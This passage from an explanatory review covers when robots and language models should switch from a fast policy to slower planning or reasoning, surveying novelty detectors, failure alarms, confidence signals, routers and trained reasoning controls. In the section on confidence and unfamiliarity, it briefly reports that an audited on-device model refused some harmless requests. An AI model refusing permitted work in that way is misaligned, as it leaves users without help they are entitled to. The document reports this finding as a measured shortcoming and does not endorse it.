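At the 90th percentile, the program was on average 2.7 times as fast as the planner and lost less than 10 per cent of its performance in three of the four collections, but it lost half in ManiSkill2. At the 99th percentile, it almost never planned in DMControl or ManiSkill2 and did little better than the fast policy alone.

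In Meta-World, the fast policy succeeded as often as the planner, so planning had almost no benefit on average. Yet at the 90th percentile, the program planned on 39 per cent of steps and took five times as long as the fast policy. The detector measures unfamiliarity, and planning may not improve the choice of action in an unfamiliar state.

The opposite error occurred in one of the ManiSkill2 tasks, stacking one cube on another. The planner succeeded in 47 per cent of attempts and the fast policy in none. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, the program succeeded in 7 per cent and took 11.6 milliseconds per step, compared with 41.9 for the planner, so it must rarely have used the planner. This is probably because the detector's collection of familiar inputs came from the fast policy's own episodes. If that policy regularly drops the cube, the detector would classify a dropped cube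 as familiar and not switch to the planner.

Goh and colleagues tried a second version of the detector that deals with this problem directly. It counts a state as familiar only if the fast policy earned at least as much reward there as the planner did on average at the same point in the episode. In MyoSuite, this version reached a 39 per cent success rate in 15.7 milliseconds per step, while the original needed 31.4 milliseconds to match it. It was also slightly faster in Meta-World. In DMControl it was slower, taking 10.8 milliseconds per step to earn the reward the original earned in 6.5, and in ManiSkill2 it brought no clear gain.

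### Planning on a fixed schedule

A detector is useful only if it chooses better moments to plan than a fixed schedule would. Goh and colleagues therefore compared their detector with a program that planned on every second, third, fifth or tenth step, regardless of the state. The table compares settings that took similar amounts of time, as far as the results allow.

| Collection | With the detector | On a fixed schedule |
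|---|---|---|
| DMControl | 785 (6.5 ms) | 743 (6.6 ms), every fifth step |
| DMControl | 745 (3.8 ms) | 699 (4.0 ms), every tenth step |
| Meta-World | 85% (9.8 ms) | 86% (10.7 ms), every third step |
| MyoSuite | 37% (22.6 ms) | 45% (19.3 ms), every second step |
| ManiSkill2 | 47% (23.3 ms) | 42% (22.3 ms), every third step |
| ManiSkill2 | 54% (33.9 ms) | 60% (28.4 ms), every second step |

The detector did better than the schedule in DMControl at every speed Goh and colleagues compared. Their explanation is that choosing when to plan matters most when only a few states need planning. With the detector, the program planned on 18 per cent of steps and kept 96 per cent of the planner's reward, while the schedule that planned on 20 per cent of steps kept 91 per cent. The margins of error around these averages overlap, although much of their width probably comes from differences between tasks,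 which affect both methods.

In Meta-World, neither method had anything to gain, since the fast policy was already as good as the planner.

In MyoSuite, the detector triggered planning far more often than necessary. A program that planned on every tenth step succeeded as often as the planner, 40 per cent of the time, and took only 6.6 milliseconds per step. MyoSuite has five tasks, each in an easier and a harder version. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, the detector triggered planning almost constantly in all the easier versions, which took 31 to 35 milliseconds per step, compared with 7 to 17 milliseconds in the harder ones. This is possibly because the easier versions vary less from episode to episode, so the collected states lie close together and even a small departure produces a high score. With only ten tasks, the success rates are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either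 way, so the difference in time is better established than any difference in success.

With only four tasks, ManiSkill2 can't show which method is better.

Planning on a schedule requires no collection of familiar states and no threshold, and the designer knows in advance how often the robot will plan. Regular planning may also bring the fast policy back on course before it has drifted far.

### Disturbances

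The case for a detector is stronger when conditions change. Goh and colleagues repeated the tests on 102 of the tasks with five disturbances at once: noise in the robot's observations, noise in its actions, sudden velocity changes, a small change in gravity and occasional pushes.

In DMControl, the disturbances reduced the planner's reward from 820 to 616 and the fast policy's from 623 to 405. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, the program raised its share of planned steps from 18 to 45 per cent and received a reward of 586, which was 95 per cent of the planner's reward in half the time. In one episode, a sudden change in a walking body's velocity raised the score above the threshold. The program planned for several steps and then returned to the fast policy.

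Under the same disturbances, a program that planned on every second step earned 577 and took 14.5 milliseconds per step, about as long as the program with the detector, which took 13.6. In undisturbed episodes, the program with the detector took only 6.5 milliseconds per step, while the other still took 14.4. The program that planned on every second step earned slightly more in those episodes, 813 compared with 785.

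Planning more often did not always help. In Meta-World, disturbances raised the share of planned steps from 39 to 82 per cent, but the success rate with switching was 49 per cent, compared with 47 for the fast policy alone and 51 for the planner alone. The disturbances made the states unfamiliar, but the planner handled them little better than the fast policy did. In MyoSuite, the share of planned steps stayed at 60 per cent, so the detector did not respond to the disturbances.

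Goh and colleagues also point out that the detector scores only the state the robot has already reached, so it can prevent a bad action in an unfamiliar state but not the earlier action that led there. They suggest using the learned model to predict unfamiliar states before the robot enters them. They did not test the program on a physical robot.

### Learning when to plan

*When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) replaces the fixed threshold with a second policy, called a meta-policy, that learns by trial and error when to plan.

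At each decision, the meta-policy chooses between one action from a fast policy and a short, medium or long plan. Each action takes one unit of time, and computing a plan takes another half unit per step, so a ten-step plan takes 5 units to compute and 10 to carry out. Planning ten steps ahead is worthwhile only if the fast policy would need more than 15 actions to get as far. The meta-policy learns to reach the goal in as little total time as possible, including planning time.

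The fast policy is an ensemble of four networks that learned by copying the planner. In environments with continuous movement, the uncertainty score is the variance of the four proposed actions. In environments with a fixed list of moves, it is the entropy of the networks' averaged probability distribution.

This entropy mixes disagreement between the networks with uncertainty within each one. If two networks give going left a probability of one and the other two give going right a probability of one, the average is an even split. The average is the same if all four networks give each direction a probability of one half, but then the two moves may be equally good, and planning would gain nothing.

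The meta-policy's inputs are this uncertainty score, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, together with the same three items from its last few decisions. Labiosa and Hanna withhold the raw state, the image or map that the fast policy receives. The fast policy does badly on layouts that differ from its training data, and a meta-policy given the raw state would have the same problem. An uncertainty score may still be informative on a new layout, provided that it rises in situations the fast policy cannot handle. Withholding the raw state also lets the meta-policy keep up as the fast policy improves, because the score falls as the fast policy learns.

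Labiosa and Hanna tested the design in five environments. In Box Push, the agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid, where one wrong move can make the task impossible. In DoorKey, it fetches a key, unlocks a door and goes to a goal. In Fetch, it controls a robot arm that has to avoid obstacles. Maze is a grid maze, and in Navigation the agent moves freely around obstacles. The table gives the average return, which is the negative of the total time, so numbers closer to zero are better. The third column uses the single plan length that worked best in each environment.

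| Environment | Meta-policy | Fast policy only | Best single plan length | Meta-policy without uncertainty | Meta-policy without history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | −24.3 | −133.0 | −44.7 | −73.9 | −110.7 |
| DoorKey | −25.1 | −135.2 | −27.2 | −27.9 | −26.1 |
| Fetch | −12.2 | −132.4 | −30.0 | −16.1 | −21.1 |
| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −24.5 | −25.0 | −19.1 |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 | −41.2 | −40.7 |

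The meta-policy beat every fixed strategy in all five environments. The advantage was large in Box Push and Fetch and small in DoorKey and Navigation, where always making a plan of the right length was almost as good.

Uncertainty and history were the most useful inputs. When Labiosa and Hanna removed uncertainty, the average return over the five environments fell from −24.1 to −36.8, and when they removed history it fell to −43.5. It fell only to −25.7 without the distance to the goal and to −27.0 without the previous choice. Most of the drop occurred in Box Push and Fetch. Labiosa and Hanna suggest that in the other environments the meta-policy could tell from its history and the distance to the goal whether the fast policy was making progress.

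The Box Push results probably overstate the value of these inputs. Without uncertainty, the meta-policy scored −73.9, although it could have scored −44.7 by always choosing a medium plan, which requires no information. Part of the drop must therefore come from training that failed to find a good strategy. Removing the distance to the goal from the inputs improved the score from −24.3 to −20.9, which also suggests that training was unreliable.

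The meta-policy adjusted sensibly to other changes. When all the layouts were familiar to the fast policy, it stopped planning. When planning took longer, it planned less but kept roughly the same mix of short, medium and long plans. Labiosa and Hanna conclude that the meta-policy had learned when to plan but not how far ahead. When they added a little randomness to the effects of actions, the share of decisions that went to the fast policy rose from about 45 to 70 per cent, and these decisions mostly replaced long plans. The agent always carries out a plan to the end, so errors build up most in long plans.

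In a further experiment in Box Push, DoorKey and Maze, Labiosa and Hanna let the fast policy keep learning from the planner's actions. As its uncertainty fell, the meta-policy gradually handed it all control.

The results are only weak evidence of how the meta-policy would perform in new situations. Each environment normally had 20 layouts. The fast policy had trained on only ten of them, but Labiosa and Hanna describe no layouts held out from the meta-policy's training. In every environment except Maze, each layout had one starting point and one goal, so the starting distance and the first uncertainty scores might be enough to identify a layout. The meta-policy could then have learned what worked in each one. A test on new layouts would show whether it had learned a general rule about uncertainty.

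Labiosa and Hanna also compared the meta-policy only with agents that made the same choice every time. They did not test a fixed schedule or a simple threshold on the uncertainty score, so it isn't clear how much the meta-policy improves on an ordinary trigger. Unlike the planner in Fast-TD-MPC, theirs used a perfect model of the world, so planning was more reliable than it would be for most robots.

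### Robots that call for a fallback

A robot can also respond to an unfamiliar situation by stopping, switching to a safer plan or asking for help. In AESOP, which Sinha and colleagues presented in 2024, a language model converts a description of what the robot sees into a list of numbers, and the robot compares it with lists from normal operation. If the new list is too different, a larger language model assesses whether the anomaly matters and which fallback plan to follow, such as which of two sites a drone might land at. The larger model takes time to answer, so to keep the robot safer while it waits, its controller chooses only movements that keep the fallback plans possible. BRACE, a controller that Liu and colleagues built, instead limits the calls to slow language models.

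A false alarm in AESOP need not interrupt the task, because the larger model can classify the situation as harmless. False alarms are a bigger problem when an alarm stops the robot or summons a person. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) try to reduce them in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. Their system, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the situation is unfamiliar and the robot's choice of action is also uncertain.

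FIPER measures unfamiliarity with two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to reproduce the first one's output on observations from successful attempts. Their outputs differ more on unfamiliar observations, so the size of the difference serves as the score.

FIPER measures uncertainty by sampling many action sequences from the fast policy for the same observation and calculating their entropy. Römer and colleagues prefer entropy to variance because a robot often has several good options. If half the sequences go left around an obstacle and half go right, their variance is large even though each one is a sensible plan. Their entropy is fairly low because they fall into two tight groups, and it would be high if they were scattered.

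FIPER sums each score over a short window of recent steps. Using the score from a single step caused many false alarms, because a robot often recovers from one odd observation. Summing from the start of the attempt, as an earlier monitor by Agia, Sinha and colleagues does, raised the alarm much later. Failed attempts tend to last longer than successful ones, so their totals grow large mainly because of their length.

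Römer and colleagues set the thresholds using successful attempts, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. Two of their three methods for setting thresholds guarantee that if a new attempt takes place under the same conditions and succeeds, the probability of an alarm is no higher than a limit the designer chooses. The guarantee does not cover how many failures FIPER will catch, or false alarms under new conditions.

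Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They included attempts under altered conditions, such as blocks of a different size. The table gives averages over the five tasks and compares FIPER's rule, which requires both scores to be high, with a rule that requires only one. The last column shows when the alarm came in failed attempts, as a share of the time limit.

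| Rule | Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms in successful attempts | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | Varies over the attempt, with guarantee | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores high | Constant, with guarantee | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both scores high | Varies over the attempt, no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score high | Varies over the attempt, with guarantee | 98% | 82% | 8% |
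| Either score high | Constant, with guarantee | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score high | Varies over the attempt, no guarantee | 100% | 95% | 2% |

Römer and colleagues set the false-alarm limit between 1 and 10 per cent. The rates of 13 and 16 per cent are higher, probably because some successful attempts took place under altered conditions, which the guarantee does not cover.

The version of FIPER chosen as the best compromise detects 91 per cent of failures. If a robot using it fails in 10 of every 100 attempts, it would raise about 9 correct alarms and 32 false ones, so more than three quarters of the alarms would be false. That might be acceptable if each alarm only started a planner for a fraction of a second, but a person who had to walk over to the robot each time would soon stop responding.

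Requiring both scores made FIPER more accurate than the other detectors compared. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it detected and the share of successes it did not flag, was 78 per cent, against 69 per cent for the next best detector. The detector most similar to the distance score in Fast-TD-MPC measured how far each observation was from clusters of observations from successful attempts. It raised false alarms in 76 per cent of successful attempts, because the robot could often handle unfamiliar conditions.

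FIPER's accuracy ranged from 96 per cent for pushing the chair to 66 per cent for sorting blocks, where guessing would score 50 per cent. These figures are slightly optimistic because Römer and colleagues picked the window lengths and type of threshold that worked best on these same five tasks. They didn't connect the alarm to a planner or a fallback, so the results don't show how many failures a robot could have avoided after the warning.

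## Confidence signals that make a language model reason longer

A language model can answer a question in a few words, which is its fast policy, or write out a long chain of reasoning first. In the slow mode, the system can also pass the question to a larger model, ask the user for clarification or decline to answer. Reasoning uses far more computation than answering directly, because computation grows with the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model writes. In *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the small open model Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 1,269 tokens of reasoning per question, but only a handful when it answered directly.

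A language model can draft an answer, measure its uncertainty about the draft and discard it before the user sees anything, whereas a robot can't take back a step. A signal that comes after the fast policy has run is therefore still early enough to trigger longer reasoning.

### The signals and what they cost

The signal that takes the least computation is the entropy of the next token, because the model computes a probability for every possible token anyway. Lewis-Lim and colleagues use two relatives of entropy. The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities. Perplexity summarizes a whole answer of *T* tokens:

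perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) × sum over *t* of log *pₜ*)

Here *pₜ* is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote at position *t*. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a perplexity of 1.67, and an answer the model was certain of has a perplexity of 1.

These measures mix doubt about the answer with doubt about how to phrase it. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a remedy called semantic entropy. The system samples several complete answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. A second, smaller model puts two answers in the same group if it judges that each implies the other. Suppose a model answers "Paris" five times, "In Paris" three times and "It's in Paris" twice. The entropy of the wordings is 1.49 bits, but the semantic entropy is zero. If the last two answers were "Lyon", the semantic entropy would be 0.72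 bits.

Sampling ten answers takes ten times as many tokens as sampling one, and comparing every pair in both directions takes 90 checks. When answers are a few tokens long, the whole process may still take less computation than a thousand tokens of reasoning. If each answer is a 500-token explanation, the system generates 5,000 tokens to decide whether to reason longer, even for easy questions. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) tries to reduce the number of samples with a Bayesian estimate of the entropy.

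A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations during a single pass, so it avoids sampling. *SEReDeEP* (2025) explains that a designer can train a probe to predict the semantic entropy that sampling would have given. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) trains one on solutions to competition mathematics to predict whether the model's current answer is right. A probe adds almost no computation to each question, but the designer must collect training examples and have access to the activations.

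The last option is to ask the model how confident it is. The model can state a probability between 0 and 1 along with its answer. In another method, called P(True), the system shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and measures the probability that the model says yes. Developers who build on another company's model sometimes have little choice but to ask. For example, the interface of the on-device model audited in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) doesn't expose the model's internal probabilities.

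*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares several of these signals on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5.

| Signal | Extra work for each question | AUROC, ordinary models | AUROC, reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | Almost none | 0.83 | 0.88 |
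| Probe on activations (SAPLMA) | Almost none, after training | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| P(True) | One short extra pass | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Stated confidence | A few extra tokens | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to obtain but the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that it still helps predict when a model will decline to answer, even after accounting for the more accurate token probabilities.

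### Reasoning only when the first answer looks doubtful

Lewis-Lim and colleagues built a trigger from four of these signals: perplexity, margin, P(True) and stated confidence. The model first answers directly. If its confidence is below a threshold, it answers again with reasoning. They tested three open models on about 10,000 questions from seven collections, covering common sense, general knowledge, mathematics, science and law exams. They used a tenth of the questions to choose each threshold, looking for the one that used the fewest tokens while keeping accuracy within one percentage point of reasoning on every question.

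For each model, the table shows the signal that led to the least reasoning. It also shows an oracle, an imaginary trigger that makes the model reason exactly when its direct answer is wrong.

| | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, always answering directly | 54.1% | 67.8% | 57.8% |
| Accuracy, always reasoning | 79.9% | 83.8% | 79.1% |
| Best signal | Margin | P(True) | P(True) |
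| Accuracy with that signal | 79.1% | 82.8% | 78.4% |
| Questions that triggered reasoning | 68% | 74% | 91% |
| Tokens saved per question | 65 of 483 | 171 of 879 | 87 of 1,265 |
| Accuracy with the oracle | 85.0% | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| Questions on which the oracle reasoned | 46% | 32% | 42% |

GPT-OSS-20B skipped reasoning on 32 per cent of questions but used only 13 per cent fewer tokens, probably because these were easy questions on which it would have reasoned briefly.

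No signal worked for every model, so a developer who changes the model would have to test the signals again. For GPT-OSS-20B, margin and perplexity did better than choosing questions at random. P(True) was the best signal for Qwen3-32B but often did worse than chance for GPT-OSS-20B. With stated confidence, the rule for choosing the threshold made all three models reason on at least 98 per cent of questions.

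The triggers mostly erred by causing unnecessary reasoning. Asked where to put a glass after drinking from it, one model chose the dishwasher, gave its answer a P(True) of 0.59, and then reached the same answer after reasoning. Unnecessary reasoning occurred on 27 per cent of questions for GPT-OSS-20B and 51 per cent for Qwen3-8B. On about 1 per cent of questions, the triggers skipped reasoning that would have corrected the answer.

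Even the oracle is a poor guide to the value of computation, because it identifies wrong answers but not which of them more reasoning would correct. GPT-OSS-20B initially answered 45.9 per cent of questions wrongly, and reasoning left 15 percentage points of those errors uncorrected, so a third of the oracle's reasoning was wasted. The wasted share was 38 per cent for both Qwen models. The oracle also beat constant reasoning by four to five points, which means that reasoning sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one.

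Some systems use the same signals to decide when to stop reasoning. *EntroCut* (2026) pauses the reasoning, adds a phrase such as "So the final answer is", and measures the entropy of the next few tokens. If the average is below a threshold, the model stops and answers. This is risky with models that commit to an answer while they reason. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested three models that answer questions about images. In one, the entropy of the final answer had an AUROC of 0.492, no better than chance, while the entropy of the reasoning reached 0.647. In a second model, answer entropy scored 0.716. *Stop When Further Reasoning Won't Help* (2026) finds that a model's confidence in its answer becomes less closely related to how settled its attention is as tasks get harder. Its method therefore keeps the model reasoning while attention is scattered, even if the model is confident in its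 answer.

### Routers

A router chooses between models. In a cascade, a small model answers first and the router passes the question to a larger one if the answer looks doubtful, so it can use any of the signals above. Other routers use only the question. RouteLLM, for instance, estimates the probability that a strong model would give a better answer than a weak one. This estimate is closer to the value of computation than a measure of doubt is, but it requires training on examples of both models' answers. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, Ramirez, Birch and Titov found in 2024 that simple confidence measures could compete with trained routers.

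*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) uses a confidence trigger inside a single model that judges which of two answers, A or B, is better. The model reasons only if it gives A and B similar probabilities and also puts noticeable probability on irrelevant tokens. FIPER, the robot alarm built by Römer and colleagues, also requires two signs of trouble at once.

### Training a model to choose

A developer can reward a model for thinking only when it helps, instead of computing a signal and comparing it with a threshold. In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) trained a small model to begin every response with one of two control tokens, which commits it to a short answer or to long reasoning. The reward is 1 for a correct short answer, 1 − γ for a correct long one, with γ between 0 and 1, and −1 for any wrong answer.

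This reward implies a rule. If a short answer is right with probability *p*, its average reward is 2*p* − 1. If a long one is right with probability *q*, its average reward is (2 − γ) × *q* − 1. The model should therefore reason when:

*q* × (1 − γ/2) > *p*

With γ at 0.2 and *q* at 0.8, the model should reason if a short answer would be right less than 72 per cent of the time. If *q* and the short answer's chance of being right are both 0.1, the model should answer at once because reasoning would not help, but a trigger based on doubt would make it reason.

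The first attempt at training failed because the model almost stopped reasoning within 120 steps. The standard algorithm averages the learning signal over all the tokens in a response, so the control token counted for much less in long responses than in short ones. Fang and colleagues fixed this by giving the control token a constant weight regardless of length. They then compared the model with the original, which always reasons, and with a router that uses a separate, larger model to judge how hard each question is. The table shows accuracy on four mathematics tests, with the average number of tokens and the share of questions that got long reasoning in brackets.

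| Test | Always reasoning | Separate router | Thinkless |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.0% (18,063) | 16.7% (9,296; 47%) | 27.3% (7,099; 100%) |
| Minerva Algebra | 95.8% (3,029) | 92.5% (795; 6%) | 94.6% (1,144; 26%) |
| MATH-500 | 86.1% (5,675) | 79.5% (2,748; 25%) | 81.8% (2,555; 52%) |
| GSM8K | 83.5% (1,919) | 85.9% (563; 2%) | 84.2% (624; 13%) |

Thinkless reasoned more on harder tests. It reasoned on every question of AIME, a difficult competition, where the router sent fewer than half the questions to the reasoning model. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the router did slightly better than Thinkless with fewer tokens. Part of Thinkless's saving came from training that shortened its reasoning, so it used 61 per cent fewer tokens on AIME even though it always reasoned there. It lost about four points on MATH-500.

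De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based their reward directly on Russell and Wefald's value of computation. For a question *x* with correct answer *y*, a chain of reasoning *z* earns:

reward = log *P*(*y* given *z* and *x*) − log *P*(*y* given *x*) − γ × (number of tokens in *z*)

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer. With γ at 0.1, the value the developers used, a chain ten tokens longer than another scores higher only if it makes the correct answer more than 2.7 times as likely. The model writes four chains for each question, and the developers train it further on those that score above the average for that question. They can calculate this reward only in training, when they know the correct answer, so the model has to learn to predict it from the question.

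De Sabbata and colleagues compared their method with STaR, which rewards only correct answers. Their 8-billion-parameter model wrote 146 tokens per question against STaR's 215 and was about as accurate. To check whether their models were adapting to each question or just writing less, they split the questions into easy and hard by whether the original model could answer them directly. The 3-billion-parameter model wrote 50 per cent less on the easy questions than on the hard ones, against 34 per cent for STaR. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote 36.0 per cent less on the easy questions, against 35.9 per cent for STaR, so it had learned to write less overall but adjusted its length to difficulty no more than STaR did.

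### An agent that chooses when to plan

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, applied the idea to a language model that acts over many steps in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. At each step the model may write a new plan before it writes an action. Before any training, they made a larger model plan at fixed intervals, and it did best at intermediate ones. In a second test, on finding a path through a network, the model that planned at every step doubled back most often, which suggests that it kept changing its plan.

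Telling the model to plan only when necessary didn't work, because it usually planned either all the time or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model on 1,024 recorded games in which a larger one had planned every 2 to 12 steps, and then let it learn from the game's rewards. The smaller model scored 0.387, slightly more than the untrained larger model's 0.379, and wrote 85 per cent fewer tokens. It also beat a model trained in the same two stages without plans. Without the recorded games, a model that learned to plan did worse than one that never planned.

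All the agents Paglieri and colleagues trained either chose when to plan or never planned, so the results show the benefit of having plans more clearly than the benefit of good timing. The agents also easily lost the ability to choose when to plan. Early experiments that penalized frequent planning often produced agents that stopped planning altogether. When the constraint on how far training could change the model was too weak, the agent planned once at the start and never again. Later, penalties on the length of plans reduced planning with little effect on the score. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that a well-trained agent absorbs the planning into its fast policy, much as Labiosa and Hanna's meta-policy handed over control to its fast policy as that policy improved.

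*AdaThinking-E* (2026) includes the entropy of the control token in the training reward, so the model's uncertainty about whether to think affects how it learns to make that choice.

### How current products decide

*Steering thinking*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, describes the thinking of Claude models as adaptive, meaning that the model evaluates each request and decides whether to think and how much. Developers can steer this with instructions and an effort level. According to a May 2026 version of Anthropic's guide to effort levels, Claude almost always thinks at the default high level and at the maximum, and may skip thinking on simpler problems at lower levels. The effort level is rather like γ in the rewards above, since it expresses how much the developer is willing to spend.

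With earlier models, developers had more control over the length of reasoning because they set a limit on thinking tokens. According to AWS, which offers Claude through its cloud service, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview accept only the adaptive mode and return an error if a developer sets such a limit. In the open models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested, users still control reasoning themselves, turning thinking on or off in Qwen3 and choosing low, medium or high effort in GPT-OSS.

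### Wrong answers with high confidence

Any trigger based on confidence fails when the model is confidently wrong, which is common. *HACK* (2025) examined wrong answers that a model gave although tests showed it had the knowledge to answer correctly. Between 9 and 43 per cent of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) had already found that these high-certainty errors occur consistently across models and data.

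Sampling several answers doesn't reveal an error that the model repeats every time, because the semantic entropy is then zero. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies these consistent errors. Larger models make far fewer inconsistent errors, but they make consistent errors at least as often. All four types of detector that the study tested performed poorly on consistent errors. Adding a probe that reads the activations of a second model helped, because different models tend to make different consistent errors.

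Stated confidence varies most from model to model. The on-device model in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* stated an average confidence of 98.8 per cent on factual questions, so a trigger set to fire below 90 per cent would almost never have fired. Its AUROC was 0.471, slightly worse than chance. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 recent models and scored them by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and guessing among four options while always stating 25 per cent scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103, about the same as a human tester, but five of the 15 models did worse than guessing. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated.

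*Alvorada-Bench* (2025) reports more encouraging results on Brazilian university entrance exams. Models were right more than 90 per cent of the time when they reported low uncertainty, and their accuracy fell steadily as their reported uncertainty rose. However, the models were probably trained on similar material.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination to the way developers train and grade models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, a guess with a 25 per cent chance of being right earns a quarter of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing.

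It is harder to establish whether overconfidence gets worse on unfamiliar questions. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models on mathematics to state their confidence before and after reasoning, then tests them on science and general knowledge. In those tests, their confidence was more accurate than that of models trained by rival methods, but it still differed from their true success rate. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' signals also separated right from wrong answers poorly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both results fit the idea that confidence is less reliable on unfamiliar questions, but these questions were also harder, which alone might explain the results. In a test by De Sabbata and colleagues on subjects outside the training set, the larger model wrote 28 per cent less than STaR and scored 36.4 to STaR's 40.2. The margins of error overlap, so the lower score may be due to chance,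 but there was no sign that the model reasoned longer because the questions were new.

### Doubt about the answer and unfamiliarity of the question

All these signals measure how unsure a model is of its answer, not how much the question differs from its training data. If someone asks a model to name a prime number, ten samples may include 2, 3, 7 and 13, so the semantic entropy is high although the question is familiar. A model that has seen a famous riddle thousands of times may give the usual solution with near certainty even after someone changes one word and makes that solution wrong.

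The detector in Fast-TD-MPC measured unfamiliarity directly, as the distance between a robot's state and familiar ones. A confidence signal detects unfamiliarity only if the model becomes less confident on unfamiliar questions, which does not always happen. The on-device model confidently answered questions built on false premises, where it should have hesitated, and it refused some harmless requests.

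## Setting the threshold: how much surprise is enough

The threshold at which an agent switches to the slow mode should depend on how serious a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. A language model that is unsure of an answer may do best to give it anyway if a mistake would matter little.

### The threshold rule

Suppose that *p* is the probability, given the signal, that the fast policy would choose wrongly. Planning costs *C*. If the fast policy is wrong, planning improves the result by *G* on average, and if it is right, planning gains nothing. Planning is therefore worth *p* × *G* − *C*, and the agent should plan when:

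*p* > *C* / *G*

*G* has to account for how often the planner fails. If the planner finds the better action only half the time, *G* is halved and the threshold for *p* doubles.

If planning uses up 1 unit of reward, the threshold for *p* is 0.1 when the possible gain is 10 and 0.001 when it is 1,000, so no fixed threshold suits both. Suppose *p* is 0.05. An agent with a threshold of 0.1 acts without planning and saves 1 unit, but it gives up an average of 0.5 if the possible gain is 10 and 50 if it is 1,000. An agent with a threshold of 0.001 plans in both cases, so when the possible gain is 10 it uses 1 unit to gain an average of 0.5. People seem to adjust, since the players in Kool, Gershman and Cushman's experiment planned more when the stakes were higher and planning could help.

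The agent observes a signal *z*, not *p*, so the designer has to translate the bar into a threshold on *z*. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the fast policy is wrong are the odds before the signal multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that value of *z* is when the fast policy is wrong than when it is right. Suppose the fast policy is wrong in 1 per cent of states, and *z* follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 when the fast policy is right and on 2 when it is wrong. A bar of 0.1 then gives a threshold of 2.2, and a bar of 0.001 gives a threshold of −0.16. At the lower threshold, the agent plans in 56 per cent of the states where the fast policy is right.

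### Expected and unexpected uncertainty

A bad outcome can be ordinary bad luck or a sign that the world has changed. *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention* (Yu and Dayan, 2005) illustrates the difference with weather forecasts. Viewers know that forecasts are sometimes wrong, and this known unreliability is expected uncertainty. If the forecasts suddenly become much worse, perhaps because El Niño has begun, viewers face unexpected uncertainty and may start to rely on other information. The same terms appear in the earlier *Expected and Unexpected Uncertainty* (Dayan and Yu, 2002).

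Expected uncertainty determines how many bad outcomes should make an agent replan. Suppose an animal has learned that pressing a lever brings a reward with probability 0.9. There is a 1 per cent chance that this probability has since flipped to 0.1, and the animal replans when a flip is more likely than not. An unrewarded press has a probability of 0.1 if nothing has changed and 0.9 after a flip, so each one multiplies the odds of a flip by 9. The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 9 to 99 after one unrewarded press, 81 to 99 after two in a row and 729 to 99 after three, so the animal replans after the third.

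For an animal trained with a reward probability of 0.6, a flip would lower the probability to 0.4, so each omission multiplies the odds of a flip by only 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Eleven omissions in a row bring the odds to about 86 to 99, and a twelfth brings them to about 130 to 99, so this animal needs twelve before a flip is more likely than not.

In practice, the animal gets a mix of rewards and omissions. Each omission multiplies the odds of a flip by some factor, and each reward divides them by the same factor, so the odds depend on how many more omissions than rewards the animal has seen. After a flip, the animal trained at a reward probability of 0.9 takes about four presses on average to see three more omissions than rewards. The animal trained at 0.6 takes about 60 presses to see twelve more.

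Even odds of a flip are the right threshold only if the benefit of replanning after a flip is twice the effort of replanning. The table shows how many omissions in a row the animal needs before replanning at other benefits, with the effort set at 1.

| Gain from replanning after a flip | Bar | Omissions after training at 0.9 | Omissions after training at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 12 |
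| 10 | 0.1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the 1 per cent chance of a flip already exceeds the threshold, so the animal should replan before anything has gone wrong.

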